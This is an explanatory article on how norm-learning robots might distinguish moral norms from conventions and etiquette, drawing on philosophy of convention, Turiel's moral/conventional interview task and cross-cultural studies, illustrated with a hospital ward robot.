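# Moral norms, conventions and etiquette in robot norm learning

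## What moral norms, conventions and norm-learning robots are

Norm learning is the area of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how machines can learn rules of conduct from the people around them. Researchers want it for hospitals, care homes and private houses, where many rules of proper behaviour are local and unwritten. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argued that a robot meant to work as a collaborator or social partner must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply "social and moral norms", a phrase that covers very different kinds of rules.

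Suppose nurses have taught a delivery robot on a hospital ward not to push people, to wait its turn, and to greet visitors. The ward supervisor then waives these rules one at a time. If she says the robot need not greet visitors today, it should stop greeting them, and that wrongs nobody. If she says it may push people out of its way, most people would say it should still hold back, since a shove hurts a patient just as much when she has approved it. The waiting rule is harder to judge. She runs the ward, so presumably she can send the robot to the front of the line at the medicine counter, but the people in that line have not agreed to lose their places and may have a fair complaint.

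The robot can get these answers right only if something it learned distinguishes the rules from one another. What could distinguish them depends on what the rules are.

### Norms and mere regularities

A norm is a standard about what people should or should not do in some context. A descriptive regularity is only a pattern in what they do, and it may or may not reflect a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) illustrates the difference with coffee. Taking coffee with milk is common, but nobody insists that others take it that way, which makes it only a widespread preference. Queueing to order is a norm because people expect it of one another.

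Under one working definition, an instruction is a norm when enough members of a community follow it and enough demand that others follow it. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) separates these two conditions, because cheating is common but few people would call it permissible. A robot that inferred approval from frequency would wrongly conclude that cheating is permissible.

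The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by people's attitudes rather than their behaviour. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), they hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members believe people must follow it, or disapprove of those who don't, and a significant proportion know that the others have these attitudes. Gaus (2014), in a review also titled *Explaining Norms*, recounts their example of an imaginary community where everyone thinks it wrong to urinate in the public pool and feels guilty about it, but does it anyway, supposing that the others comply. Brennan and his colleagues say the community still has the norm. Even with a complete record of what people did in the pool, a robot that learned from behaviour alone would learn the wrong rule.

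Gaus criticises the method because he sees no reason why a good explanatory model of behaviour should cover every case in which English speakers would use the word "norm". He also points out that the definition leaves out personal norms, the standards that someone keeps to whether or not anyone else shares them. This omission matters less for a robot that learns from a group, since the robot is meant to learn shared standards.

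### Moral norms, conventions and etiquette

A moral norm is one that people consider binding because breaking it would cause harm, be unfair or violate rights, regardless of local rules or what the person in charge says. This disputed definition owes much to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who based a well-known test for children on it. Philosophers tried for decades in the second half of the twentieth century to define morality and came nowhere near consensus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The same entry cautions that "moral" can mean the opposite of either immoral or non-moral (legal or aesthetic, for example). Only the second sense is used here, so a community can hold a norm as moral and be badly mistaken about it.

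A convention is a norm that could have been different and whose force depends on a group's shared practice or an authority's decision. Etiquette is the part of convention that governs manners, such as how to greet visitors.

The philosopher David Lewis made precise the idea that a convention could have been otherwise in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, suppose two porters pushing beds approach each other in a hospital corridor, and each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps right and the other left, the beds meet head-on and each gets 0.

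Neither side of the corridor is inherently better, so a porter's choice depends on what it expects the oncoming porter to do. If it expects the other to keep right with probability *p*, keeping right has an expected payoff of *p* and keeping left has 1 − *p*, so right is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Once most porters keep right, every newcomer has reason to do the same, which keeps *p* high and sustains the pattern without any explicit agreement.

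The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents Lewis's definition of a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation to which everyone conforms and expects everyone else to conform. People must have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each must prefer that everyone conform if at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have preferred on the same condition had it been the established one. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened "everyone" to "almost everyone".

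The corridor rule differs from the rule against pushing because it has an alternative that would have worked just as well. People could have kept left instead of right, but it is hard to name a practice of shoving patients that would have served them equally well.

Greeting visitors fits Lewis's definition of convention less neatly. The form of a greeting may solve a coordination problem, since two people who both bow or both offer a hand avoid confusion, but it is not obvious that the duty to greet at all solves one. Several philosophers have objected that the definition is too narrow in this way. Wayne Davis gives the example of fashion, since people do not usually care how others dress. Margaret Gilbert objects instead that a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes that hardly anyone still follows, which Lewis would have to deny is a convention.

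Lewis's definition also contains no "should". He thought conventions would become norms on their own, because people come to expect conformity and resent its absence. Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue in *Norms and Conventions* that the two remain distinct. A Lewis convention exists only while people generally conform and want to conform if others do. A norm can exist without that behaviour or desire, but it requires people to accept a rule and to regard criticism of those who break it as legitimate. On their view, the porters' habit of keeping right becomes a norm only when people regard it as legitimate to criticise a porter who keeps left. For a robot, this criticism matters most, so the definition of convention above starts with a norm and takes from Lewis only the idea that the norm could have been different.

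The "should" in etiquette is hard to classify. Someone who doesn't send a thank-you note has not necessarily acted immorally, yet many philosophers want to say that the person owed the note regardless of what the person wanted.

### The grounds view

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Southwood rejected two standard accounts of how moral norms differ from conventional norms that people take just as seriously. On the Form View, the difference is in logical form, since moral judgements are universal or unconditional and conventional ones are not. On the Content View, the difference is in subject matter, since moral judgements concern something like respect for persons and conventional ones concern appearances or tradition.

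Edmundson (2012), in a Jotwell review of Southwood's article, reports the objection to the Content View that a judgement may have suitably moral content even when the speaker's own justification appeals to law or custom. One nurse may think pushing people is wrong because it hurts them, and another only because the ward handbook forbids it. The sentence "do not push people" is the same in both cases, so a robot that records only the sentence does not record the nurse's reason.

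Southwood's alternative, which he and his co-authors also adopt in *Explaining Norms*, is the Grounds View. It distinguishes moral from social norms by how the people who hold them would justify them. A norm is social if their justification rests at least partly on a presumed social practice, and moral if it doesn't rest on one at all. The book's stock example of a social norm is the rule among Oxford dons that one passes the port to the left. A don asked to justify the rule would say, at least in part, that this is the done thing at Oxford.

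Practices can still matter to morality indirectly. Once everyone in the corridor keeps right, a robot that speeds down the left is likely to injure someone. This is wrong because of a principle about injury, and the local habit only determines which side is dangerous. Southwood allows that a practice may "activate the conditions" under which a moral principle applies without grounding that principle. The supervisor could therefore switch the ward to keeping left, with due notice, but she could not make running into people acceptable.

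Gaus objects that the Grounds View has no room for a norm that is both moral and dependent on practice. Many philosophers, including John Rawls and Cristina Bicchieri, think that some duties of justice bind only if enough other people honour them. Respect for property, Gaus's example, seems to be such a norm, and the rule about waiting one's turn may be another. If that is right, a designer who sorts every rule into one of two categories will misclassify some of the rules that people on a ward argue about most.

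### What a norm-learning robot takes in and puts out

A robot can learn norms from people who tell it what to do or correct it afterwards. In experiments for *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people who taught norms to a simulated robot did both without prompting, and shifted between the two depending on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was performing.

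A robot can also learn norms by watching others. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put AI models into simulated shops and cafés where the other agents obeyed a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. Each model had 200 steps to work out the rule from what the others did and from a red X that marked each violation. In 55.3% of the test episodes that followed, the best language model finished its task without breaking the rule. The models could sometimes adjust after being sanctioned themselves, but they made poor use of the sanctions other agents received.

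Watching also has a built-in limit. The psychologist Bertram Malle pointed out in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that some norms show up only as the absence of a behaviour. On a well-run ward nobody pushes anybody, so a robot could watch for months without seeing the rule against pushing applied.

Surveys avoid this problem. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. They took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. This may be because some prohibitions concern harm, which is bad anywhere,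 but the published definition of a norm doesn't include people's reasons, so the figures can't show whether this explanation is right. The plan is for a robot to start with a list like this, supplemented by training manuals and staff interviews for a job like nursing assistant, and then refine it using feedback from users.

What comes out is a rule: a behaviour, a context, and a deontic label, "deontic" meaning to do with duty and permission. Olson and Forbus use three basic labels. An act is obligatory if one must do it, impermissible if one must not, and optional if one may do it or leave it. They add two broader labels for cases where less is known or less is required. Permissible covers obligatory and optional, and omissible covers optional and impermissible. A separate entry records how often people do the thing, so that eating on the bus, for instance, comes out as omissible and rare.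 The ward robot's three rules might look like this, with a last column that the format does not contain:

| Behaviour | Context | Label | After the supervisor's waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a person | Anywhere on the ward | Impermissible | Still wrong |
| Waiting one's turn | Medicine counter | Obligatory | Depends on the claims of those waiting |
| Greeting a visitor | Ward entrance | Obligatory | No longer required |

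Waiting and greeting have the same label but differ in the last column. Finer labels do not obviously help to separate them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz replace the three labels with a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), so that a robot can tell a suggestion from a requirement. But greeting could also score near 1 in a strict hospital that insists on it. The severity of people's reactions is not enough alone either, since Li and colleagues note that people punish breaches of arbitrary rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm.

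The designer of a norm-learning robot must first decide whether it should treat moral norms differently from other norms. She can have it learn every norm in the same way, fix a few prohibitions in advance and leave the rest to learning, or have the robot work out for itself which norms are moral. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put AI models in charge of a simulated household robot during the Korean Lunar New Year and supplied the family's customs, such as serving elders before children. Then they reversed the customs. Of 57 runs that had passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. That is what one wants with a convention. In another scenario in the benchmark, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it, and there one would hope the robot would be much less willing to accept a reversed rule.

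The other question is whether a robot that always conforms to the norms it has learned is morally competent or only imitates moral competence well. Suppose it never pushes anyone, waits when it should, and greets whoever comes through the door. As philosophers tend to use the term, moral competence requires the ability to judge and act for the relevant reasons, as well as reaching the accepted answer. The nurses refrain from pushing because it hurts people. The robot may refrain because its evidence shows that nurses disapprove of pushing. On the Grounds View, that is the wrong kind of reason for a moral judgement, however reliably the robot behaves.

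## How psychologists test whether a rule is held as moral or conventional

A rule's wording does not show why people hold it, so a designer who wants to know which of a ward's norms the nurses regard as moral has to find out from the nurses. Asking them directly whether a rule is "moral" is unreliable, because people use the word in many ways. Developmental psychologists had a similar problem with small children, and since the 1970s they have used the moral/conventional task to deal with it. In this interview, a person judges a misdeed and then says whether it would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, or if it happened somewhere else. Elliot Turiel designed the task to settle a dispute about how children develop.

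### The dispute with Piaget and Kohlberg

Turiel was a student of Lawrence Kohlberg, who had built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all three thought children develop their morality largely by reasoning about their own experience. Turiel disagreed with the other two about where children start in that development.

Piaget considered young children heteronomous, meaning that they equate morality with obeying adults' rules. Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, report that he expected children to outgrow this by the age of 8 to 10 and credited the change to their dealings with other children, who are their equals, rather than to their parents. Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because they know that adults are likely to punish it.

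On either account, a five-year-old should see a rule against hitting and a rule against wearing pyjamas to school as the same kind of rule, because both come from adults, who could cancel either. Turiel held instead that children think about morality and convention as separate domains from early on, a view known as social domain theory. He argued that they learn about the two in different ways. A child who sees another child cry after being hit can tell what is wrong with hitting, but nothing about pyjamas shows that they are wrong for school.

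### What Turiel took from philosophers

To test his view, Turiel needed a way to tell whether a child was judging a rule as moral or conventional. He found it in the features that philosophers had proposed to define morality, some of which an interviewer could ask a four-year-old about.

R. M. Hare had proposed that moral rules must be universalisable. For him this was a point about language, meaning that moral rules cannot name or describe particular individuals. Turiel used the idea to predict that people's answers about moral rules would show what psychologists call generality. If a girl thinks it morally wrong to push someone off a swing at her school, she should think it equally wrong to do it at a school in another country, or to have done it last year, if the circumstances are similar.

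Turiel took from Alan Gewirth the idea that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that they apply regardless of a person's own wishes or an institution's practices. A child who holds the rule against pushing as moral should therefore say that pushing would be wrong even if the head of her school said there was no rule against it, a pattern called authority independence.

Turiel also held that morality concerns harm, justice and rights. He based his account of convention mostly on the work of John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley. He expected people to defend conventions by pointing to social coordination. He left other features that philosophers had proposed out of the test, such as that moral rules override all others.

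*A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality* argues that researchers should define "moral" before testing anyone. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether they disagree about children or only about the word, and anything a group called moral would count as moral. However, the results then depend on the definition, which critics such as Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt consider too narrow for many non-Western cultures.

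### How to run the task

The interviewer needs short stories about misdeeds, some that she expects people to treat as moral and others as conventional. For small children, the stories come with drawings. Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016), in *Following My Head and My Heart*, used hitting, shoving, name-calling, teasing, stealing a snack and grabbing a toy as moral transgressions. Their conventional transgressions were eating spaghetti with one's fingers and calling one's mother by her first name. The researchers did not tell the children what happened to the victims, so the children had to work out the consequences.

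After each story, the interviewer asks a fixed series of questions, called probes. The table below applies them to a story about a child who hits another child and a story about a child who comes to school in pyjamas. Most of the wording is adapted from Ball and colleagues and from *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (Smetana, Jambon and colleagues, 2012). The authority question follows *No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026).

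| Probe | Question | Hitting, if held as moral | Pyjamas, if held as conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Is it OK or not OK to do that? | Not OK | Not OK |
| Seriousness | Is it a little bit bad or very bad? | Usually very bad | Usually a little bit bad |
| Authority | If your teacher said it was okay, would it be okay? | Still not OK | OK |
| Rule | What if there was no rule about it? | Still not OK | OK |
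| Generality | Would it be OK at another school? | Still not OK | OK |
| Punishment | Should the child get in trouble, a little or a lot? | Usually a lot | Usually a little or not at all |
| Justification | Why is it wrong? | "It hurts", "It isn't fair" | "It's not allowed", "People don't wear them to school" |

Domain theorists classify a rule by the child's answers about authority, rules and generality, which they call criterion judgements. A child holds the rule as moral if she says that the act is wrong, that permission would not make it right, and that it would be wrong elsewhere too. She holds it as conventional if she says that the act is wrong here but would be fine with permission and fine elsewhere. Some children give one answer of each kind, which fits neither pattern.

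Researchers use the justification to check the other answers. Reasons that mention harm, fairness or rights support a moral classification, while reasons that mention custom, social order, what the teacher said or the risk of punishment support a conventional one. Most researchers also ask about seriousness, punishment or both, although neither is part of the definition.

The authority question makes sense only if the child has already called the act wrong, so Yucel and colleagues asked it only in those cases. The generality question needs a setting where the act would mean much the same thing. Home is a fair comparison for hitting, but it doesn't work well for wearing pyjamas because people are supposed to wear them there. Young children also need practice using the answer options. Ball and colleagues taught children to point to one of three faces, ranging from neutral to a deep frown, and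 broke up the interview with a game.

Smetana and colleagues scored each moral answer 1 and any other answer 0, then averaged the scores for each probe over four stories. A child who said that hitting, shoving and teasing would be wrong even without a rule, but that name-calling would be fine without one, would score 0.75 on the rule probe.

### What children answer

Researchers ran many studies of this type between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. They used what they took to be clear moral violations, such as unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, and clear conventional ones, such as chewing gum in class or talking without raising one's hand. The results overwhelmingly fitted Turiel's prediction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*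 counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. A typical three-year-old in this research says that hitting is wrong "because it hurts", even if teachers allow it, but accepts that pupils may call a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

This was strong evidence against Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories, which ruled out such answers at that age. It is weaker evidence that every rule is either moral or conventional, because the researchers had picked stories they expected to fit clearly into one domain.

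The difference is also smaller than these summaries may suggest. A 2022 meta-analysis combined 95 effect sizes, each measuring how far apart the answers about moral and conventional rules were in one comparison. They came from 18 studies of 2,707 children with an average age of 7.3 years, and the overall difference was moderate. A secondary analysis, which used estimates for some missing statistics, covered 248 effect sizes from 46 studies and 4,469 children.

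In the meta-analysis, participants judged moral and conventional rules differently on every type of probe. The difference was larger on the criterion probes (authority, rules, generality and whether anyone could change the rule) than on probes about acceptability or punishment. When each type was analysed separately, the difference clearly grew with age only on the criterion probes. Its size also depended on which moral and conventional rules the researchers asked about.

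Ball and colleagues found a different ranking of the measures among 108 children aged three and a half. On a three-point scale, the children's average seriousness ratings were 2.44 for moral transgressions and 2.10 for conventional ones. The averages were 2.31 and 2.12 for the combined criterion probes, and 2.47 and 2.29 for punishment. After excluding variation due to other measured factors, the kind of transgression accounted for about 20% of the variation in seriousness, 12% in the criterion answers and 6% in punishment. Seriousness ratings therefore best distinguished the two kinds of transgression at this age. The ranking probably differed because the children in the meta-analysis were on average twice as old, and criterion answers distinguish the two kinds more clearly as children grow.

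In Ball and colleagues' data, the average criterion scores for the two kinds of transgression differed by 0.19, while individual children's scores typically varied by more than half a point. The task can therefore show how a group regards a rule, but a single respondent's answers may easily give the wrong impression.

### Why the wording of the authority question matters

Researchers use the label "authority independence" for more than one question. Smetana and colleagues interviewed 70 American children three times over a year. Their authority question was whether hitting would be OK if the teacher didn't see it, which tests whether the child thinks an act is wrong only if someone is watching. They also asked whether hitting would be OK if all the teachers got together and said that kids could hit. They classed this as a question about changing rules, but it is closer to what a robot designer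 needs to know, because a ward supervisor who waives a rule is giving permission rather than failing to see someone break it.

At the first interview, when the children were about three years and five months old on average, 80% of their answers to the "didn't see" question were moral, and this rose to 92% a year later. On the question about all the teachers, the share was 69% at first and 63% a year later. Children who were better at working out what other people think and want became more willing to let the teachers change the rule. Smetana and colleagues interpret this as greater flexibility, so a "conventional" answer here is not always less mature.

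Yucel and colleagues asked 30 four-year-olds whether various acts would be okay if a teacher allowed them, and the answers did not reliably distinguish moral from conventional rules. The children said the act would still not be okay in about 70% of answers about moral violations, such as hitting and pushing, and in 64% of answers about conventional violations, such as wearing pyjamas to school or sitting in the wrong place. However, they rated the moral violations as more serious.

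The problem was mainly with the conventional rules, which the children would not let the teacher waive. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* notes that preschoolers are often rigid about conventions, which may explain the result. The sample was small and the result goes against most earlier work, though it agrees with a previous study of four-year-olds in the same line of research. Newly trained staff might similarly treat every rule in the handbook as fixed, and a designer who relied on the authority question would then classify too many rules as moral.

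### Protest, attention and arousal

Interviews require children to reason about odd hypothetical cases, so researchers have also studied how children react when someone breaks a rule in front of them. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that a child's protest is especially informative when the rule-breaking does not affect the child, because the child is then demanding that someone else follow the norm.

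From about the age of three, children object to people who break the rules of a simple game as well as to people who harm others, according to *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*. Protest alone therefore does not show whether a child holds a rule as moral or conventional. But in experiments summarised by Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds enforced moral rules on both their own group and outsiders, and conventional rules only on their own group. They also protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a conventional one. These experiments test the interview's criteria through behaviour, by checking whether children apply a rule to everyone and whether they let others opt out of it.

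Yucel and colleagues showed videos to 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 university students. Each video ended with one woman starting to destroy a drawing or clay sculpture that lay in front of another woman. In the moral version, the second woman had made the object and owned it. In the conventional version, nobody owned it, and the first woman broke the rules of a game by using her hands instead of a tool. The final scene was the same in both versions, so any difference in reaction had to come from what viewers knew about the rule.

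Viewers' pupils, which widen with emotional arousal, grew by an average of 0.10 millimetres during the moral transgression and 0.01 during the conventional one. The researchers found no sign that this gap depended on age. Viewers also spent slightly more of the scene looking at the victim of the moral transgression (17.2%) than at the bystander in the conventional one (14.6%).

The researchers measured the two pupil reactions at different points, which weakens the comparison. They had planned to use identical moments but later decided that the moral transgression began sooner, when the woman touched the other's work. The type of transgression explained only about 9% of the variation, far too little to classify a rule from one person's reaction. The experiment also cannot show whether arousal helps children to draw the distinction, as some theorists believe, or results from drawing it.

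Afterwards, participants divided three flowers between the two women. Adults gave the offender fewer than the other woman, to the same extent in both versions, and children did not penalise either offender. Willingness to punish therefore did not distinguish the two kinds of rule.

The age at which the distinction appears depends partly on the measure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children's judgements, emotions and actions reveal a moral perspective by their third birthday. In *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues (2012) interviewed 70 children aged two and a half to four. As a group, the children already distinguished moral from conventional transgressions on every criterion.

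A study from Munich suggests that the distinction is still forming at the lower end of that range. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed 93 children from the age of two and a half to three and a half. The children watched puppets harm others, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly, and the researchers recorded whether the children protested and whether they judged the acts acceptable. At two and a half, the correlation between a child's moral and conventional judgements was 0.78, so children who were strict about one kind of transgression were usually strict about the other. A year later, the correlation was 0.30. Children who protested more than others against moral transgressions at the first session tended to do so again at the second, but protest against incorrect sorting showed little such consistency.

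This gives some support to the idea that children begin with something like a single notion of what is not allowed, although they would outgrow it years earlier than Piaget or Kohlberg thought. The correlation alone cannot prove this, because it would also be high if every child judged harm more harshly than bad sorting but some children were stricter than others about everything.

### Which probes a designer can rely on

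The authority and generality probes are the best starting point for a robot that learns from adults. They follow directly from the definition of a moral norm, they separated moral from conventional rules better than the acceptability or punishment probes in the pooled evidence, and they work better with older participants. But nearly all of that evidence comes from children judging clear cases, and the results from adults judging less typical cases are more disputed.

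An interviewer on the ward could ask several nurses whether it would be all right to push people if the supervisor allowed it, or in a hospital that had no rule about it. She should ask about permission explicitly, since "What if nobody saw?" is a different question. She should also ask why the act is wrong. Adults can usually give a reason, and it may show that a nurse who says the supervisor can't waive a rule is thinking of the law or hospital policy rather than the patient.

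Seriousness ratings can make a convention look moral or a moral norm look conventional, although they take only one question and worked well with preschoolers. Nurses would probably rate keeping left in the keep-right corridor as very serious because beds could collide, yet the keep-right rule is a convention. The four-year-olds interviewed by Yucel and colleagues thought that taking more chalk than another child was about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school. In earlier work that they review, six- and eight-year-olds rated such unfairness as worse than breaking a convention but less serious than hitting. A robot that used a seriousness threshold to pick out moral norms could therefore easily classify unfairness as a breach of convention, and people waiting at the medicine counter would complain of unfairness if the robot went ahead of them.

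Seriousness ratings also depend on who is judging and how the story is told. Ball and colleagues found that more empathetic children rated teasing and name-calling as more serious. They also found that answers to the authority, rule and alterability probes varied together, while answers about seriousness and punishment each varied separately, which suggests that these questions measure different things. In research described in Emotion Researcher's *No fair!*, children normally rated moral violations as more serious than unfair or conventional ones, but when the researchers made harm more salient, they rated all three as equally serious.

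A designer should still record how serious people think a violation is, because their ratings indicate how careful the robot needs to be not to break the rule by mistake. The designer should store these ratings separately from the answers about authority and generality, which indicate whether the supervisor can waive the rule.

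## How reliable the line between moral and conventional is

Domain theorists have mostly tested clear cases from the schoolyard. A hospital robot will learn from adults, some of whom grew up in other countries, and many of the acts it encounters will be harder to classify as moral or conventional.

Turiel linked morality to harm, justice and rights, but critics have found some exceptions. People condemn some acts they call harmless, no matter who permits them, and accept some harmful acts once an authority permits them. Researchers still argue about how much these exceptions matter.

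### Whether the line holds in other cultures

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987) interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and Christians and Jews in a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a dog sleeping in the road. But the Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father died, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both to be serious transgressions and, judging by their answers to the follow-up questions, saw them as moral violations. They treated hardly any of the rules they lived by as conventional.

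Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindus believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that could arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. To someone with these beliefs, the son and the widow are hurting somebody. The Indians and the Americans could therefore share a principle about harm and disagree only about what causes it.

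This is a good reply for these two cases, but a defender of Turiel could use it for nearly any case by suggesting some harm that people might believe in. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) therefore asked their participants who was hurt and how. They described acts meant to be shocking but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, or a man having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs, with the richer Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in between. Social class mattered much more than location, and participants of lower socio-economic status moralised more in all three cities. A designer therefore can't assume that a ward's surgeons and cleaners will agree just because they live in the same town.

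The weak point was the test of what counted as moral. Haidt and his colleagues asked whether the person who did the act should be "stopped or punished in any way", and whether it would be all right if one country practised the act and another did not. They left out the question about authority. Shweder's team had also asked about punishment, but domain theorists reject that question because people punish breaches of convention too.

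Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues met this objection in two studies, one in Mongolia (2016) and one with Chinese participants (2020). They used acts like Haidt's, including cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple, and asked whether anyone had been harmed. Their questions about authority and generality were close to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they themselves called harmless. The encyclopedia treats the cross-cultural question as open and recommends more studies this careful. Domain theorists have also run many cross-cultural studies, but these mostly used schoolyard misdeeds, and none asked participants whether they thought the acts were harmful.

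Some people treat even a textbook convention as a moral rule. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, cite a 1987 study by Mordecai Nisan of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. Most of the children's answers treated addressing a teacher by his first name as a moral matter, while American children usually accept it if the teacher does.

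### Harm that people accept

Kelly and colleagues ran their own experiment to look for exceptions of the other kind. They noticed that researchers had asked only about the sort of harm children do to each other, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online, mostly in the United States. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each.

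In one story, an officer on a cargo ship finds a sailor drunk on watch and whips him five times. One version takes place in 2004 and the other 300 years earlier, when whipping was legal and common. About 90% of participants condemned the modern whipping, while about half accepted the historical one. The gap was much smaller for slavery, which 11% said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said was OK in the American South.

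Six other stories varied what the authorities allowed. The table gives the share of participants who said the act was OK.

| Act | When prohibited | When not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

If harm always triggered the moral pattern, the two columns would be nearly equal. But Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, objected that many participants may have considered the harm justified. A participant who thinks rough treatment is acceptable preparation for capture by an enemy would condemn a sergeant for abusing trainees against Pentagon orders, but not if there were no such orders. She objects to his disobedience, so her answers don't show that she would accept a harm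 she thought wrong if the Pentagon allowed it.

Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009), in *On the Morality of Harm*, answered that they had chosen such cases deliberately. They were testing the hypothesis that people give the moral pattern for any harmful act they consider wrong, for whatever reason, and the results count against it. The results do not rule out the narrower claim that Sousa and colleagues proposed instead, that people consider a harmful act wrong regardless of authority or place if they think it is unjust or violates someone's rights.

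Stich and colleagues found this claim close to trivial. Some rights are local, such as the right 15-year-olds then had to drive in New Zealand, which its parliament could have withdrawn. The claim must therefore concern rights that people regard as universal and impossible to take away. Someone who thinks an act violates such a right, but accepts that an authority could permit it, contradicts herself. The narrower claim may therefore be uninteresting as psychology, but a designer can still use it by asking nurses whether an act wrongs the patient as well as whether it hurts.

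The size of Kelly and colleagues' effects is also uncertain. In their data, 41% of participants switched from condemning the whipping to accepting it when it was set in the past, but only 16% did in a partial replication by Sousa and colleagues. For whipping with and without official permission, the figures were 17.5% in the original study and 3% in the replication, although the figures for commando training were the same in both. The replication's samples were only a fifth to a sixth as large, which may explain the differences.

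"Is it OK?" can also sound like a question about the rules of the time. A participant who says it was OK to whip sailors 300 years ago may mean only that people then allowed it. In *The case of the drunken sailor*, Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet (2012) concluded that researchers needed to change how they measure generality. In *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, a reply to a later critic, Quintelier and Fessler said the original result had held up in the 2012 study after confounds were removed.

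Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, used clear injustices instead of debatable cases. They read seven stories to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. In the stories, a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, rapes a woman, or does something similar. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

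The researchers expected people to judge less harshly in these conditions, a hypothesis they call moral parochialism. Condemning someone can earn a good reputation and deter future offenders, but mostly among one's neighbours, so evolution may have made people care less about distant wrongs. In all seven societies, participants judged the acts less harshly when they were distant in time or space. An authority's approval had a clear effect on their judgements in four of the societies.

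Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same answers, counting how often people who had called an act bad still did so after the change. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of responses stayed on the bad side of the scale, and most responses did not soften at all.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had predicted only weaker condemnation, never reversals. Their point is that the changes lean one way. Participants who softened their judgement outnumbered those who hardened it by more than 4 to 1 after an authority's approval, 9 to 1 for acts long ago and 11 to 1 for acts far away. Piazza and Sousa's count of responses that stayed on the bad side shows a smaller imbalance in the same direction, with 16% softening and 10% hardening.

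Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, repeated the study with six of the stories in Seoul and Los Angeles, using a nine-point scale where 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant neutral. When community leaders approved of the act, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.43 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.38 in Seoul. Participants judged the acts less harshly when leaders approved, but still thought they were clearly wrong.

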